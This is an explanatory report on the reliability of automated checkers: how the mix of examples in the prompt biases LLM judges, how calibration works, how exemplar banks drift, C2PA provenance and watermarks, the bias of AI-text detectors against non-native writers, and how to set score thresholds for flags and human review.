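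That set also had one question about causes, two about the order of events and one asking for a description, whereas the other sets had two about causes and one of each other type. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this difference can't explain the jump, because the judge's marks differed by only about nine points between question types. But they compared the questions being marked, and the confound is in the questions shown as examples.

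Their better argument comes from prompts with a single example. Sets whose one example was an acceptance produced higher marks than sets whose example was a rejection, by 5.1 points on NExT-QA and 7.4 on MSVD-QA. One of the accepting sets had the usual mix of questions. But there were only two sets of each kind, and on NExT-QA one accepting set scored slightly below one rejecting set (58.4% against 58.7%).

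The order of the examples might have contributed too, since a set with three acceptances is more likely to end with an acceptance. Ahmad and colleagues kept the order within each set fixed, so they didn't measure its effect. They also didn't test stronger skews, so a prompt with four rejections might still make the judge too strict.

If the result holds more widely, it probably affects many judges. Developers tend to choose good answers as examples or take them from a strong system's output, so most of the examples are acceptances. Developers writing moderation prompts may instead illustrate the rule mainly with violations.

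### One set of examples can mislead

Ahmad and colleagues also measured how much the results depended on which examples they drew. They drew five separate random sets from the NExT-QA training data and compared prompts containing one example with prompts containing none. In this part of the study, they gave the examples to both the video model and the judge.

With no example, the judge marked 55.1% of the NExT-QA answers correct. With one example from the first of five sets, it marked 71.2% correct, and a researcher who had only that set would have reported the 16.09-point gain as a success. Across the five sets, the share ranged from 53.1% to 71.2%. The average gain was 5.88 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with five sets (p = 0.126). On MSVD-QA, one example lowered the share by 3.4 points on average.

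Prompts with four examples were much steadier. If we leave out the acceptance-heavy set, the other four differed by 4.2 points on NExT-QA and 2.1 on MSVD-QA. This affects how many sets a developer needs to try. If results vary between sets with standard deviation *s*, the average over *n* sets has a standard error of

*s* / √*n*.

For one example on NExT-QA, *s* was 6.81 points, so five sets give a standard error of about three points, and a developer would need about 46 sets to reduce it to one. For four examples, *s* was 1.97, and four sets are enough. (These are rough figures, since each *s* comes from only four or five sets.)

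Beyond the first few examples, adding more usually helps little. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a way to decide whether a judge can replace human annotators, varied the number of randomly chosen examples from zero to fifteen on five datasets. In most cases the results changed little beyond three to five, although two Gemini models kept improving up to fifteen on one dataset. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, likewise describes three to five labelled examples as an important way to improve performance. A developer who wants to balance two labels equally would need an even number, such as four or six.

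A prompt without examples is also worth testing, because it avoids the risk of unbalanced labels. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports that examples improved toxicity detection for only one of four models, GPT-4o, and only when the prompt contained at least three.

### Do newer judges behave the same way?

Llama-3.1-8B is small, and old by the standards of late 2026. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten newer judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on a similar task. Each judge had to mark Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 very hard questions, and was given the correct answers. One prompt contained a bare instruction, another added more detail and four examples, and the longest contained fourteen examples, detailed rules and a step-by-step procedure.

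The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the choice of prompt hardly changed this, but it did change the kind of errors they made. False accepts made up 81.3% of the errors with the bare prompt and 52.4% with the longest. A judge with average accuracy gets only about 21 of the 600 answers wrong, of which about 17 would be false accepts under the bare prompt and 11 under the longest. Switching from the bare prompt to the longest would therefore lower its acceptance rate by only about two points.

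This is some reassurance about strong judges on questions with a known answer, but it doesn't test Ahmad and colleagues' finding. Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not vary the balance of labels, and they changed the instructions along with the examples. They also took most of the correct verdicts from the judges' own near-unanimous votes, which probably overstates the judges' accuracy. Changing the prompt altered 17.5% of the verdicts on the 47 answers that divided the judges, compared with 2.5% over the whole set. If label balance still affects newer judges, the effect is most likely to appear on borderline items.

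The evidence of a problem is clearer in content moderation. Mazzoni and Failla tested two models, Jev and Laya, that return a probability or a choice instead of writing text. For each post, they retrieved the five most similar posts and showed them to the model with their human labels. On about 14,000 tweets, these examples raised Jev's accuracy at spotting offensive posts from 69.7% to 74.0%, but lowered Laya's from 74.5% to 52.9%. With the examples, Laya classified many more posts as offensive.

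The examples caused false positives for Laya, whereas Ahmad and colleagues' judge produced more misses. Both models moved towards answering yes, but Laya had to say whether a post was offensive and the judge whether an answer was acceptable. If this is not a coincidence, the wording of the question determines which kind of error a lopsided prompt produces, though two models are too few to establish this.

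With retrieval, the developer also no longer controls the balance of labels, because every item gets its own set of examples. If a harmless post resembles five offensive ones, the judge sees five examples labelled "offensive". Those labels may be useful evidence, and Jev apparently benefited from them, but a model that mostly copies the majority label will flag the post.

A bias found in older models may not persist in newer ones. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared five judges and found almost no preference for the first of two answers, a bias that earlier work had stressed. The finding concerns the order of the answers, not the order of the examples. The remedies Soumik describes change the instructions, swap the answers or combine several verdicts, but do not test the effect of worked examples.

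### Balancing the examples

One remedy that adds no expense is to show the judge equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, all the balanced sets kept the judge's acceptance rate within 2.5 points of the human rate. For a judge that gives scores, the equivalent is to show a good answer and a bad one with their scores. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tests this as one of its variants.

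Half and half may not be the right balance for every task. People accepted 56.5% and 63.5% of the answers in the two datasets, so a balanced prompt also roughly matched the true proportions, and the experiment can't show whether the balance or the match mattered. In a moderation queue where one item in 1,000 breaks a rule, a balanced prompt would be far from the true proportion, and no prompt of four or six examples could match it. A developer would have to try several mixtures on real items and count both missed violations and false alarms.

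A developer should also try several balanced sets, because results still differ from one balanced set to another. Ahmad and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over at least four sets, alongside a result without examples. In a working system, the judge could mark each item with several sets and take the majority verdict, which would take several times the compute. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging three different models' ratings brought the ratings about 35% closer to human ones, but neither team tested a vote across example sets.

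### Correcting the label prior

A developer can also leave the examples unchanged and correct for the label prior they create, which is how strongly the prompt favours each verdict before the judge processes the item.

Zhao and colleagues estimate it by keeping the examples and replacing the item with something meaningless, such as "N/A". Suppose that a judge with three acceptances in its prompt gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.2 for the meaningless item. It gives a real answer 0.7 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No", so without a correction it would accept. Dividing each probability by the one for the meaningless item gives

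Yes: 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875

No: 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5.

These become 0.37 and 0.63 when rescaled to add up to 1. The judge rejects the answer because it scored lower than the 0.8 that the prompt scored alone.

In general, let *p* be the judge's probability of "Yes" for the real item, and let *q* be its probability of "Yes" for the meaningless one. The corrected verdict is "Yes" when *p*/*q* > (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *p* > *q*. The correction therefore moves the judge's threshold from 0.5 to *q*, which is 0.8 in this example.

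The method, called contextual calibration, raised GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 61.0% to 85.9% with four examples in the prompt. It also reduced the standard deviation of that accuracy across different sets of examples from 10.9 points to 1.3.

The correction assumes, however, that an unbiased model would give a meaningless item equal probabilities. That is doubtful for a judge that compares answers with a reference, because "N/A" is a wrong answer to most questions and an unbiased judge should reject it. A low *q* would then reflect good judgement, and the correction would lower the threshold and let bad answers through.

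Another method, batch calibration, estimates the prior from real items. It averages the log-probability of each verdict over a batch and subtracts these averages from each item's log-probabilities. This suits batches where the two verdicts are about equally common. If only 0.1% of the items break a rule, a good judge should give "no violation" a higher log-probability on average, and the method would remove that difference as if it were a bias. Typical innocent items would then score close to the threshold, and the judge might flag nearly half of the innocent items.

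Bhatt and Ivanova avoid this by averaging over a small set of labelled items in which each verdict is correct equally often. About 100 items were enough for a stable correction. On one set of yes-or-no reading questions, their method raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 59.0% to 87.9%. The version trained to follow instructions started at 86.6% and gained only 2.1 points, so a judge that already performs well may have little to gain.

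A correction also works reliably only for the prompt it was calculated for. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied one to a different prompt format, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of cases, and the figure was the same for a different model. A developer who changes the examples should therefore recalculate the correction.

Subtracting a constant moves the threshold but cannot change the ranking of the items. Mazzoni and Failla measured Laya's ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen offensive post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On the tweets, labelled examples lowered AUROC from 0.80 to 0.70, and subtracting a constant cannot repair that. On posts from Bluesky, another social network, the examples raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.72, but accuracy fell from 62.2% to 50.5%. The ranking had improved there but the threshold was in the wrong place,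 which subtracting a constant can fix.

Ahmad and colleagues expect label-prior correction to work on their judge but did not test it, so how much of the 29.5-point excess it would remove is unknown.

### Comparing the judge with people

Of these remedies, only human verdicts can reveal a judge whose errors happen to cancel out, but few researchers collect them. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of studies using a language-model judge explicitly checked it against human judgement.

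The comparison of the judge's verdicts with human ones should use items from the judge's own task and count false accepts and false rejects separately. A developer who compared only acceptance rates would have approved the first balanced set on NExT-QA, despite its 82 errors. People should mark the answers before they see the judge's verdicts, as Ahmad and colleagues' annotators did. A second model given the same prompt can't replace the human markers, because the same examples can mislead it too.

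## Recording where examples and checked items come from

A label looks the same whether or not the person who chose it had seen the checker's verdict. Unless someone recorded at the time whether they had, an auditor usually can't find out later. The same is true of the wording of the rule and the post in which an image appeared. The operator has to keep these records for its examples. A checked item sometimes comes with provenance data, such as a signed history from a camera or an invisible watermark from an image generator, but outsiders create that data and most items arrive without any.

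### What to record about an exemplar

The fields below would let an auditor find most of the faults described so far. They are also part of the documentation that a pre-deployment audit would check.

| Field | What an auditor can find with it |
|---|---|
| The original item, or a description where the law forbids keeping it | An image that never broke the rule, or the wrong file stored after a correct decision |
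| The caption, account and surrounding post | An image that broke the rule only where it first appeared |
| Who labelled it, and which languages they read | One person's repeated misreading, or a dialect that nobody on the team speaks |
| The rule and its version | Entries that a later change in the rule has made wrong |
| The labeller's reason | Reviewers who agreed on the label but not on why |
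| Whether the labeller had seen the checker's score or a colleague's label | Labels that repeat an earlier judgement instead of testing it |
| How the item reached the labeller, and which exemplar it matched | Wrong entries that descend from an earlier wrong entry |
| Later appeals, comments and reviews | An entry whose flags reviewers keep overturning but which nobody removes |

Recording which version of a rule each entry was judged under takes almost no effort and can save a lot of work. Suppose a platform relaxes its rule on satire, and 600 of the 10,000 entries in its bank were judged under the old wording. At two minutes each, reviewers can check those 600 in 20 hours. Without the version field, they would have to check the whole bank, which would take 333 hours, so they probably wouldn't do it.

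Recording the reason for each decision, as well as the label, can expose mistakes. Meta added the Colombian police cartoon to its image bank under one rule, then defended the cartoon's removal on appeal under another. A log of outcomes would have shown agreement unless it also recorded the reasons, which would have revealed that nobody at the appeal had endorsed the original ground for adding the image.

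A label is weaker evidence that the checker was right if the labeller saw the checker's score first. An auditor might find that a fresh review overturns 8% of the labels given with the score visible and 2% of the others. But the items with visible scores probably came from the queue of flagged items and may have been harder to label. To measure the score's influence, the operator would have to hide it from reviewers on a random share of items.

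### How upheld flags become new examples

An operator can turn upheld flags into new examples with little extra work, because a reviewer has already decided on each one. This is risky because the reviewer saw only the items the checker flagged, and may have upheld some flags just because the checker raised them.

Suppose the checker flags 1,000 items and 200 of the flags are wrong. Reviewers uphold all 800 correct flags and half of the wrong ones. The exemplar set gains 900 entries, of which 100, or about 11%, are wrong. If reviewers had upheld only a tenth of the wrong flags, the set would have gained 820 entries, of which 20, or about 2.4%, were wrong.

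In general, let *w* be the share of flags that are wrong and *u* the wrongful uphold rate, which depends on how reviewers respond to a confident checker. If reviewers uphold every correct flag,

error share among new entries = *wu* / (*wu* + 1 − *w*).

If they also reject some correct flags, the share is higher. With *u* at 0.5, rejecting one correct flag in ten raises it from 11% to 12%.

The formula is easier to follow as odds. There was one wrong flag for every four correct ones, and the review multiplied those odds by *u*, leaving one wrong entry for every eight correct ones. If these new entries alone produce the next flags, and a wrong entry attracts *k* times as many matches as a correct one, the odds are multiplied by *ku* each round. If *k* is 1 and *u* is 0.5, the odds halve and the set gradually gets cleaner. If *k* is 3 and *u* is still 0.5, the odds grow by half, and the share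 of wrong flags goes from 20% to 27% and then to 36%. Popular harmless images are therefore the most likely to make that share keep growing. This is a simplification, since older entries go on producing flags and an exact copy adds nothing to a bank.

A bank can also drift as flagged images are added to it. In the 25-digit hash from Ofcom's example, a threshold of 90% lets two digits differ. If a flagged image that differs in two digits becomes an exemplar, the bank can match images that differ from the original in four digits. Those images score 84% against the original, which alone would not have matched them. After five such steps the difference can reach ten digits, so the bank can match images that score only 60% against the original, even though the threshold hasn't changed.

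If an operator draws a language-model judge's worked examples only from upheld flags, every example will be a violation. The operator should also draw from rejected flags, so that the examples include non-violations.

The simplest protection is to have someone relabel each candidate, without seeing its score, before it enters the set. The operator should also record which exemplar the candidate matched, so that reviewers who find a wrong entry can recheck everything that descends from it.

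### How signed records and watermarks work

Media files already have a standard for recording this kind of lineage. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, publishes a specification for attaching a history to an image, video or recording. The attached record is called a Content Credential or manifest.

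C2PA (2025) describes a signed record of a file's history, called a manifest. A camera, editing program or image generator records what it did to the file, such as "created" or "edited", in statements called assertions. It adds a cryptographic hash of the file, which ties the manifest to that file alone. It then signs the manifest with a secret key, and a certificate links the key to a named signer. A program called a validator can later check the file by recomputing the hash, testing the signature and looking for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities. If another program edits the file, it can write a new manifest that lists the earlier version as a "parent".

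A watermark is in the content itself. An encoder changes the pixels or the sound too slightly for people to notice, and a decoder looks for the pattern of changes. A watermark holds much less information than a manifest, often just a reference number, but it can survive a screenshot that discards the manifest. The number can then be used to look up a full record on a server.

Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, worked out in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) what a checker could conclude from different combinations of manifest, watermark and perceptual-hash results. They assumed that a secure cloud service had made and signed the file and had stored a watermark number and a perceptual hash for it. Of 60 possible combinations, 20 justified high confidence. In all 20, either the attached manifest validated or the watermark led to a stored manifest whose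 hash matched the file exactly. If the watermark was readable but the hash didn't match, someone had probably edited the file and confidence was low. A perceptual-hash match alone justified the least confidence. Young and colleagues recommend showing weak results to forensic investigators but not to the public, and a trained reviewer is arguably closer to an investigator.

### What a valid or broken record shows

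A valid manifest shows that the signed statements belong to this file and have not changed since the signer made them, but it does not show that they are true. According to TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma*, a validator cannot establish that nothing happened before the first signature or that the signer deserves trust. C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity, so a reviewer needs to see who signed as well as the tick.

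A broken record can mean tampering, but it can also have an innocent cause, such as an expired signing certificate. When the certificate expires, the manifest expires with it unless someone added a trusted time stamp while the certificate was still good. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, describe an image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State that validated in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. They also found that different validators could give contradictory verdicts on the same file, and that some still accepted certificates that the issuer had withdrawn.

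Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. C2PA responds that it uses certificates the way web browsers and PDF signatures have for decades, and that it now certifies products. The researchers object to how the specification puts the underlying cryptography together, not to the cryptography itself, and say that certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves. Some of their suggestions went into version 2.3 of the specification in January 2026, but they say version 2.4 in April addressed none of their concerns.

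In one C2PA software library, according to Docs.rs' *Enum ValidationState*, "invalid" means that the program could not parse the manifest, or possibly that a developer had switched validation off. A reviewer may well take the word to mean forgery, so she needs the reason for the failure and, if possible, a second validator's result.

### Why a missing record is weak evidence

A missing record leaves the origin unresolved, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) puts it. How little it tells a reviewer depends on how many genuine files arrive with a record. Let *p* be the chance that a photograph is fabricated before she looks for a record, and *r* the share of genuine photographs that reach her with a valid camera record. If fabricated ones never have such a record, then

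chance of fabrication when the record is missing = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)).

With *p* at 10% and *r* at 5%, the answer is 10.5%, so she has learned almost nothing from the missing record. If 95% of genuine photographs arrived with a record, the answer would be 69%.

The available evidence suggests that *r* is small. Few cameras write manifests, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes strip them. In a test archived in the AI Incident Database, the Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it to eight platforms. None of them kept the credentials on the video or let users see them, and only YouTube displayed any indication of its origin.

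Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran two larger audits of how often platforms label AI content. In autumn 2025 it put 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. In March 2026 it ran the second audit with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105. All but Instagram had improved. These figures don't measure exactly how many records survive, since a platform may read a record and not display it, and some generators hadn't attached one.

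Platforms also miss some records that reach them. The press standards body IPTC explains that Meta's image generator writes its disclosure in one metadata field, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently don't check. OpenAI and Google both use C2PA manifests, but Pinterest recognised only OpenAI's.

A missing generator's mark is slight evidence that an image is genuine. If a third of AI images carry a readable mark and genuine photographs never do, its absence lowers a 10% chance of fabrication to about 7%. This is not enough to clear an image, especially since people who want to deceive can choose tools that leave no mark.

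Honest people may have good reasons to remove a provenance record. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS about a documentary maker whose editing software asked for her name and email address during installation. She later wants to send journalists footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, but the provenance data might identify her. Young and colleagues make a related point about people who film atrocities without any provenance tools. A reviewer who treats missing records as suspicious will be hardest on witnesses like these.

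From January 2027, California will require large platforms to keep standard provenance data where technically feasible, according to Young and colleagues. Missing provenance data may then become somewhat stronger evidence, but only for files from cameras and programs that write such records.

### When an accurate record produces a misleading label

In May 2024 Meta began labelling posts "Made with AI". It relied partly on C2PA and IPTC metadata, which editing programs write when someone uses an AI feature. Photographers soon found the label on real pictures. Today in Digital Marketing reported that Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, said he had only flattened an image into a JPG. He had used an Adobe program, and Meta applied the label even though he had unticked the option.

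In *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, published by Partnership on AI, Meta reports that its system was labelling content with only minor AI edits. The metadata may have been correct in many of these cases. It recorded that someone had used an AI tool, but the label turned this into a claim about how the picture was made, an error that a better signature or a sturdier watermark would not have prevented.

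In July Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info", which users could click for details. Data Phoenix reports that Meta later moved the label off the post itself for content that people had only edited with AI. The new wording is less often false, but it covers both a retouched portrait and a wholly invented scene, so a reviewer who sees only the label learns less from it. Young and colleagues recommend showing which part of the picture changed, along with a thumbnail of the original, which would help the reviewer more. They warn that someone could deliberately discredit a real photograph by making a trivial AI edit, because an accurate record of that edit would make the picture look synthetic to anyone who saw only a summary.

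Complaints have continued. Tampa Bay 28's *Instagram flags wildlife photos as AI fake content, raising concerns for conservationists* describes a photographer who spent two days getting a picture of a rock wren. Instagram marked the picture "likely made with AI", although he had only cropped it.

Watermark detectors can err as well. Google's SynthID Detector, which looks for watermarks from Google, OpenAI and two other companies, opened to the public in October 2026. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact found that it classified five apparently genuine pictures posted by politicians as made or edited with Google AI. Google changed the tool after Full Fact showed it the results, and the detector now labels the five pictures "Unsure".

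Full Fact calls the five cases likely false positives, which seems suitably cautious. Its evidence is that the pictures look normal and the people who posted them deny using AI. But one councillor said he hadn't "knowingly" edited his, and some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without telling the user. The five cases also don't give an error rate, since Full Fact had been checking politicians' images for months and picked these because the results looked wrong.

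### How people react to incomplete records

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested how flawed provenance records affect trust in honest media. They showed 595 people in the US and UK a mock Twitter feed with nine images and videos. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted each one and how much they agreed with a claim about it, then rated the same posts again with provenance details attached. For about half of the participants, some posts were marked as having incomplete provenance, meaning that someone had edited the file without updating the record, or invalid provenance, meaning that someone had tampered with the record. Feng and colleagues did not explain the marks beforehand.

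| State of the record | Honest posts: trust | Honest posts: belief in the claim | Deceptive posts: trust | Deceptive posts: belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.19 | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.66 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 | −0.68 | −0.57 |

The rows contain different posts, so the differences between them aren't due to the marks alone. It is cleaner to compare people who saw the same honest news article with and without a mark. The incomplete mark lowered trust by 0.48 points more than the ordinary display did. For another news article, the invalid mark lowered trust by 1.13 points more than the ordinary display.

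Participants appear to have taken a fault in the record to mean that the picture itself was faulty. One suggested replacing "incomplete credentials" with "unreliable source", which means something different. The warnings also slightly raised trust (by 0.08 points) in posts with normal records in the same feed.

Only one honest post had the incomplete mark, and the participants were ordinary social media users who had never seen these symbols. Trained reviewers may do better. Still, the result gives platforms a reason to explain an incomplete record in words, such as "edited in a program that does not write records", rather than show it as a coloured warning.

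### Detecting AI text when there is no record

Text is harder to mark than images. Young and colleagues note that C2PA manifests work only in files with room for metadata, such as PDFs and Office documents. They add that paraphrasing can defeat text watermarks, which are also unreliable on short passages. Anthropic was watermarking AI-generated text by August 2026 to comply with EU rules, but a reviewer with a pasted paragraph from an unknown source will often have no provenance data to check. Some reviewers use AI-text detectors, which guess the origin from the writing itself.

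Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word. Language models tend to write predictable text, so low perplexity counted as a sign of AI. But people who write in a second language may also use common words and simple constructions.

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on human-written essays. The detectors were almost always right about 88 essays by American eighth-graders. But on average they wrongly flagged as AI-written 61% of 91 essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. At least one detector flagged 89 of them, and all seven flagged 18. These figures are from Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025),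 which includes the study.

All seven detectors misjudged the same 18 essays. If their mistakes had been independent, all seven would have agreed on about three essays at most. The 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, which suggests that the detectors shared a weakness. Using one detector to confirm another's verdict is therefore risky.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether changing an essay's wording changed the detectors' verdicts. When they asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. When they asked it to simplify the American essays, the detectors flagged more. A student could therefore avoid being falsely accused of using AI by having ChatGPT reword their essay. A single instruction to use more literary language also cut the detection rate for essays ChatGPT had written from as much as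 100% to at most 13%.

The detectors tested date from early 2023, the sample was small, and the TOEFL essays came from a single forum, so 61% can't be taken as the error rate of a detector on sale in 2026. In June 2026 Indicator reported that Pangram, a current detector, often mislabels rhyming AI text as human, but this doesn't show whether current detectors still treat non-native writers unfairly. A school or publisher that wants to use a detector would have to test the current version on text that its own non-native writers are known to have written without AI.

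Until it has done so, a detector's score is a poor substitute for a record, because it contains no facts the reviewer can check, such as who made the file or when. If the outcome matters, she can ask the writer for drafts or the document's version history, or talk to the writer about the text. As with photographs, a lack of drafts or other records is not evidence of how the text was produced.

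## Setting the threshold for a flag

A matching bank, a face search and an AI-text detector all produce a score, and their operators have to decide how high a score justifies a flag. They may choose a round number such as 0.8 or 90% because it sounds like a degree of certainty. The right cut-off depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how common violations are. For a face search, it also depends on the size of the database.

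### Why a similarity score is not a probability

In Ofcom's hash example, a score of 92% means that 23 of 25 digits agree, not that the image has a 92% chance of breaking a rule. If the banked image is a harmless cartoon, a copy that scores 100% breaks no rule.

The scale of a face-matching score is arbitrary. Cognitec, whose software UK police use to search custody photographs, scores each comparison from 0 to 1. Idemia, whose software the Home Office has chosen as the replacement, uses a scale that runs into the thousands. In a National Physical Laboratory test, Idemia's scores for pairs of photographs of the same person ranged from 3,981 to 18,922. Because Cognitec's scale looks like a probability, an officer could easily mistake a score of 0.8 for an 80% chance that she has found the right man.

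Scores from different programs are not comparable either. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, notes that some police forces use a threshold of 0.6 for live cameras. That is not necessarily more lenient than 0.8 on the custody database, because the two systems use different software. A language-model judge does produce a probability, but it is the probability of the next word and changes with the examples in the prompt.

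To convert scores into probabilities, an operator can collect items whose true status she knows, group them by score and count the violations in each group. If 300 of the 1,000 items that scored between 0.80 and 0.85 break the rule, an item with a score in that range has about a 30% chance of breaking it. This conversion holds only while the incoming items resemble the ones she counted. A checker is calibrated if its scores already work as probabilities. Under the definition used in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026), 95% of the items that a calibrated checker scores at 0.95 are true positives.

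### What each kind of mistake costs

Let *p* be the probability that an item breaks a rule, C_fp the cost of a false positive and C_miss the cost of a miss. If the operator flags the item, she is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so flagging costs (1 − *p*) × C_fp on average. If she lets it go, the average cost is *p* × C_miss. She should flag it when letting it go would cost more:

*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_fp

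which rearranges to

*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_miss).

If a miss is as bad as a false positive, the cut-off is 50%. Muric and Minton give the same figure for an operator who only wants to minimize the number of mistakes. The cut-off falls to 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive, and rises to 90% if the reverse is true.

The harm from a false flag and the harm from a missed case are hard to estimate, but the rule depends only on their ratio. A police force could ask how many innocent people it would be willing to investigate to avoid missing one offender. If the answer is nine, its threshold is a 10% chance of guilt. The two harms usually fall on different people, though, and the people who choose the threshold may suffer neither.

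The harm from a false positive also depends on how often reviewers uphold it. Suppose that checking a flag counts as 1 unit of harm, wrongly pursuing an innocent person as 500, and a miss as 100. If reviewers uphold 2% of false positives, each one does 1 + 0.02 × 500 = 11 units of harm on average, and the cut-off is 11/111, or about 10%. If they uphold 20%, the average harm is 101 units and the cut-off is about 50%. This calculation leaves out the time spent reviewing correct flags, which would make little difference here. An operator who justifies a low threshold by pointing to human review therefore needs to know how often reviewers uphold false positives.

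### How the base rate changes the threshold

The same score can justify a flag on one platform but not on another. Suppose a score is 100 times as common among violations as among innocent items, so seeing it multiplies the odds of a violation by 100.

| Base rate | Odds before the score | Odds after the score | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 100 to 999 | 9% |

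If a miss costs four times as much as a false positive, the cut-off is 20%, and the operator should flag the item on the first platform but not on the second. In general, let *b* be the base rate. The score has to multiply the odds by more than

(C_fp / C_miss) × (1 − *b*) / *b*

to justify a flag. When violations become ten times rarer, the evidence has to be about ten times stronger. An operator who tests a checker on a set with equal numbers of good and bad items, and keeps the threshold that worked best there, will usually set it far too low for real traffic.

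In a face search, the base rate is the share of searches in which the person sought has a photograph in the database. A burglar who has probably been arrested before is more likely to be in the database than a tourist. A detective looking for the burglar should therefore be more confident in a candidate match than one looking for the tourist, even if both candidates have the same score.

### Sending only middling scores to reviewers

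An operator with too few reviewers can use two thresholds. The system takes no action on items below the lower one, acts automatically on items above the upper one, and sends the rest to a reviewer.

The cost rule gives both thresholds. If a review costs *r* and reviewers never make mistakes, a review is worth its cost when *r* is less than both *p* × C_miss and (1 − *p*) × C_fp, that is, when

*r* / C_miss < *p* < 1 − *r* / C_fp.

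With *r* = 1, C_miss = 50 and C_fp = 20, reviewers should see every case where the probability that a flag is correct lies between 2% and 95%. If they uphold half of the false positives, a review prevents only half as much harm from wrong flags, and the upper threshold falls to 90%. Poor reviewing makes automatic action look better, though improving the review might be the better choice.

Muric and Minton instead fix the number of items that reviewers can handle and look for the best pair of thresholds. If misses and false flags are equally bad, reviewing an item with probability *p* of deserving a flag prevents an average of *p* or 1 − *p* mistakes, whichever is smaller. That is half a mistake at 50% and a twentieth of one at 95%, so reviewers should start with the items nearest 50%. If one is worse than the other, the most valuable item to review is the one at the cost rule's cut-off, which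 is 10% when misses are nine times as bad as false flags.

In their simulations of 10,000 items, with most scores near 0 or 1, the best pair of thresholds reached an F1 of about 0.93 when reviewers saw 20% of the items. F1 combines precision and the catch rate, and a perfect score is 1. Reviewing more items brought smaller and smaller gains. They then applied the method to scores from their own software, which decides whether two records describe the same person or thing. They calculated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs going to reviewers.

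Muric and Minton did not know which pairs really matched, so they calculated this high F1 from the mistakes they would expect if the scores were calibrated. They acknowledge this and say the exercise demonstrates that the procedure runs on real scores. If the software had been confidently wrong about a tenth of the pairs, the calculated F1 would have been just as high.

The main weakness of the two-threshold rule is that reviewers don't see confident mistakes. In the earlier example of a bank with ten wrong entries, 2,045 of 12,035 daily flags were wrong. If those 2,045 flagged images were exact copies of the stored images, they would all score 100% and the system would delete them without review, while reviewers spent their time on slightly altered copies of images that belonged in the bank. A violation that resembles nothing in the bank would score close to zero and also go unreviewed.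 Two thresholds work well when the comparison is uncertain, but they can't help with a faulty exemplar unless reviewers also see a random sample of the confident decisions.

### Why a larger database needs a higher threshold

Each extra photograph in a face-search database is another chance of a false match. Let *f* be the probability that photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and *N* the number of reference photographs. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that none of them produces a false match is (1 − *f*)^*N*, so

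chance of at least one false candidate = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

With *f* at one in 10 million, this gives:

| Reference photographs | Chance of a false candidate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 180,000 | 1.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.5% |
| 19,000,000 | 85% |

The laboratory tested Cognitec's software with about 180,000 photographs, but police can search about 19 million, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test. (POST gives the number as over 16.5 million, which would make the chance 81%.) To keep the chance at 1.8% with 19 million photographs, the operator would have to raise the threshold until *f* fell to about one in a billion.

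The formula wrongly assumes that *f* is the same for every face. Suppose instead that 10% of faces have an *f* of one in a million and the other 90% never produce a false match. The average is still one in 10 million. With 180,000 photographs, 1.6% of searches would return a false candidate, almost the same as before. With 19 million, the figure would be 10% instead of 85%, because only searches for the first group of faces could return one. A test on a small database can't easily distinguish these two cases, so the 85% isn't a reliable forecast.

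The comparisons are not independent either. The 180,000 test photographs came from about 116,000 people, and a man who resembles the suspect in one custody photograph probably resembles him in others. Image quality can also change *f*.

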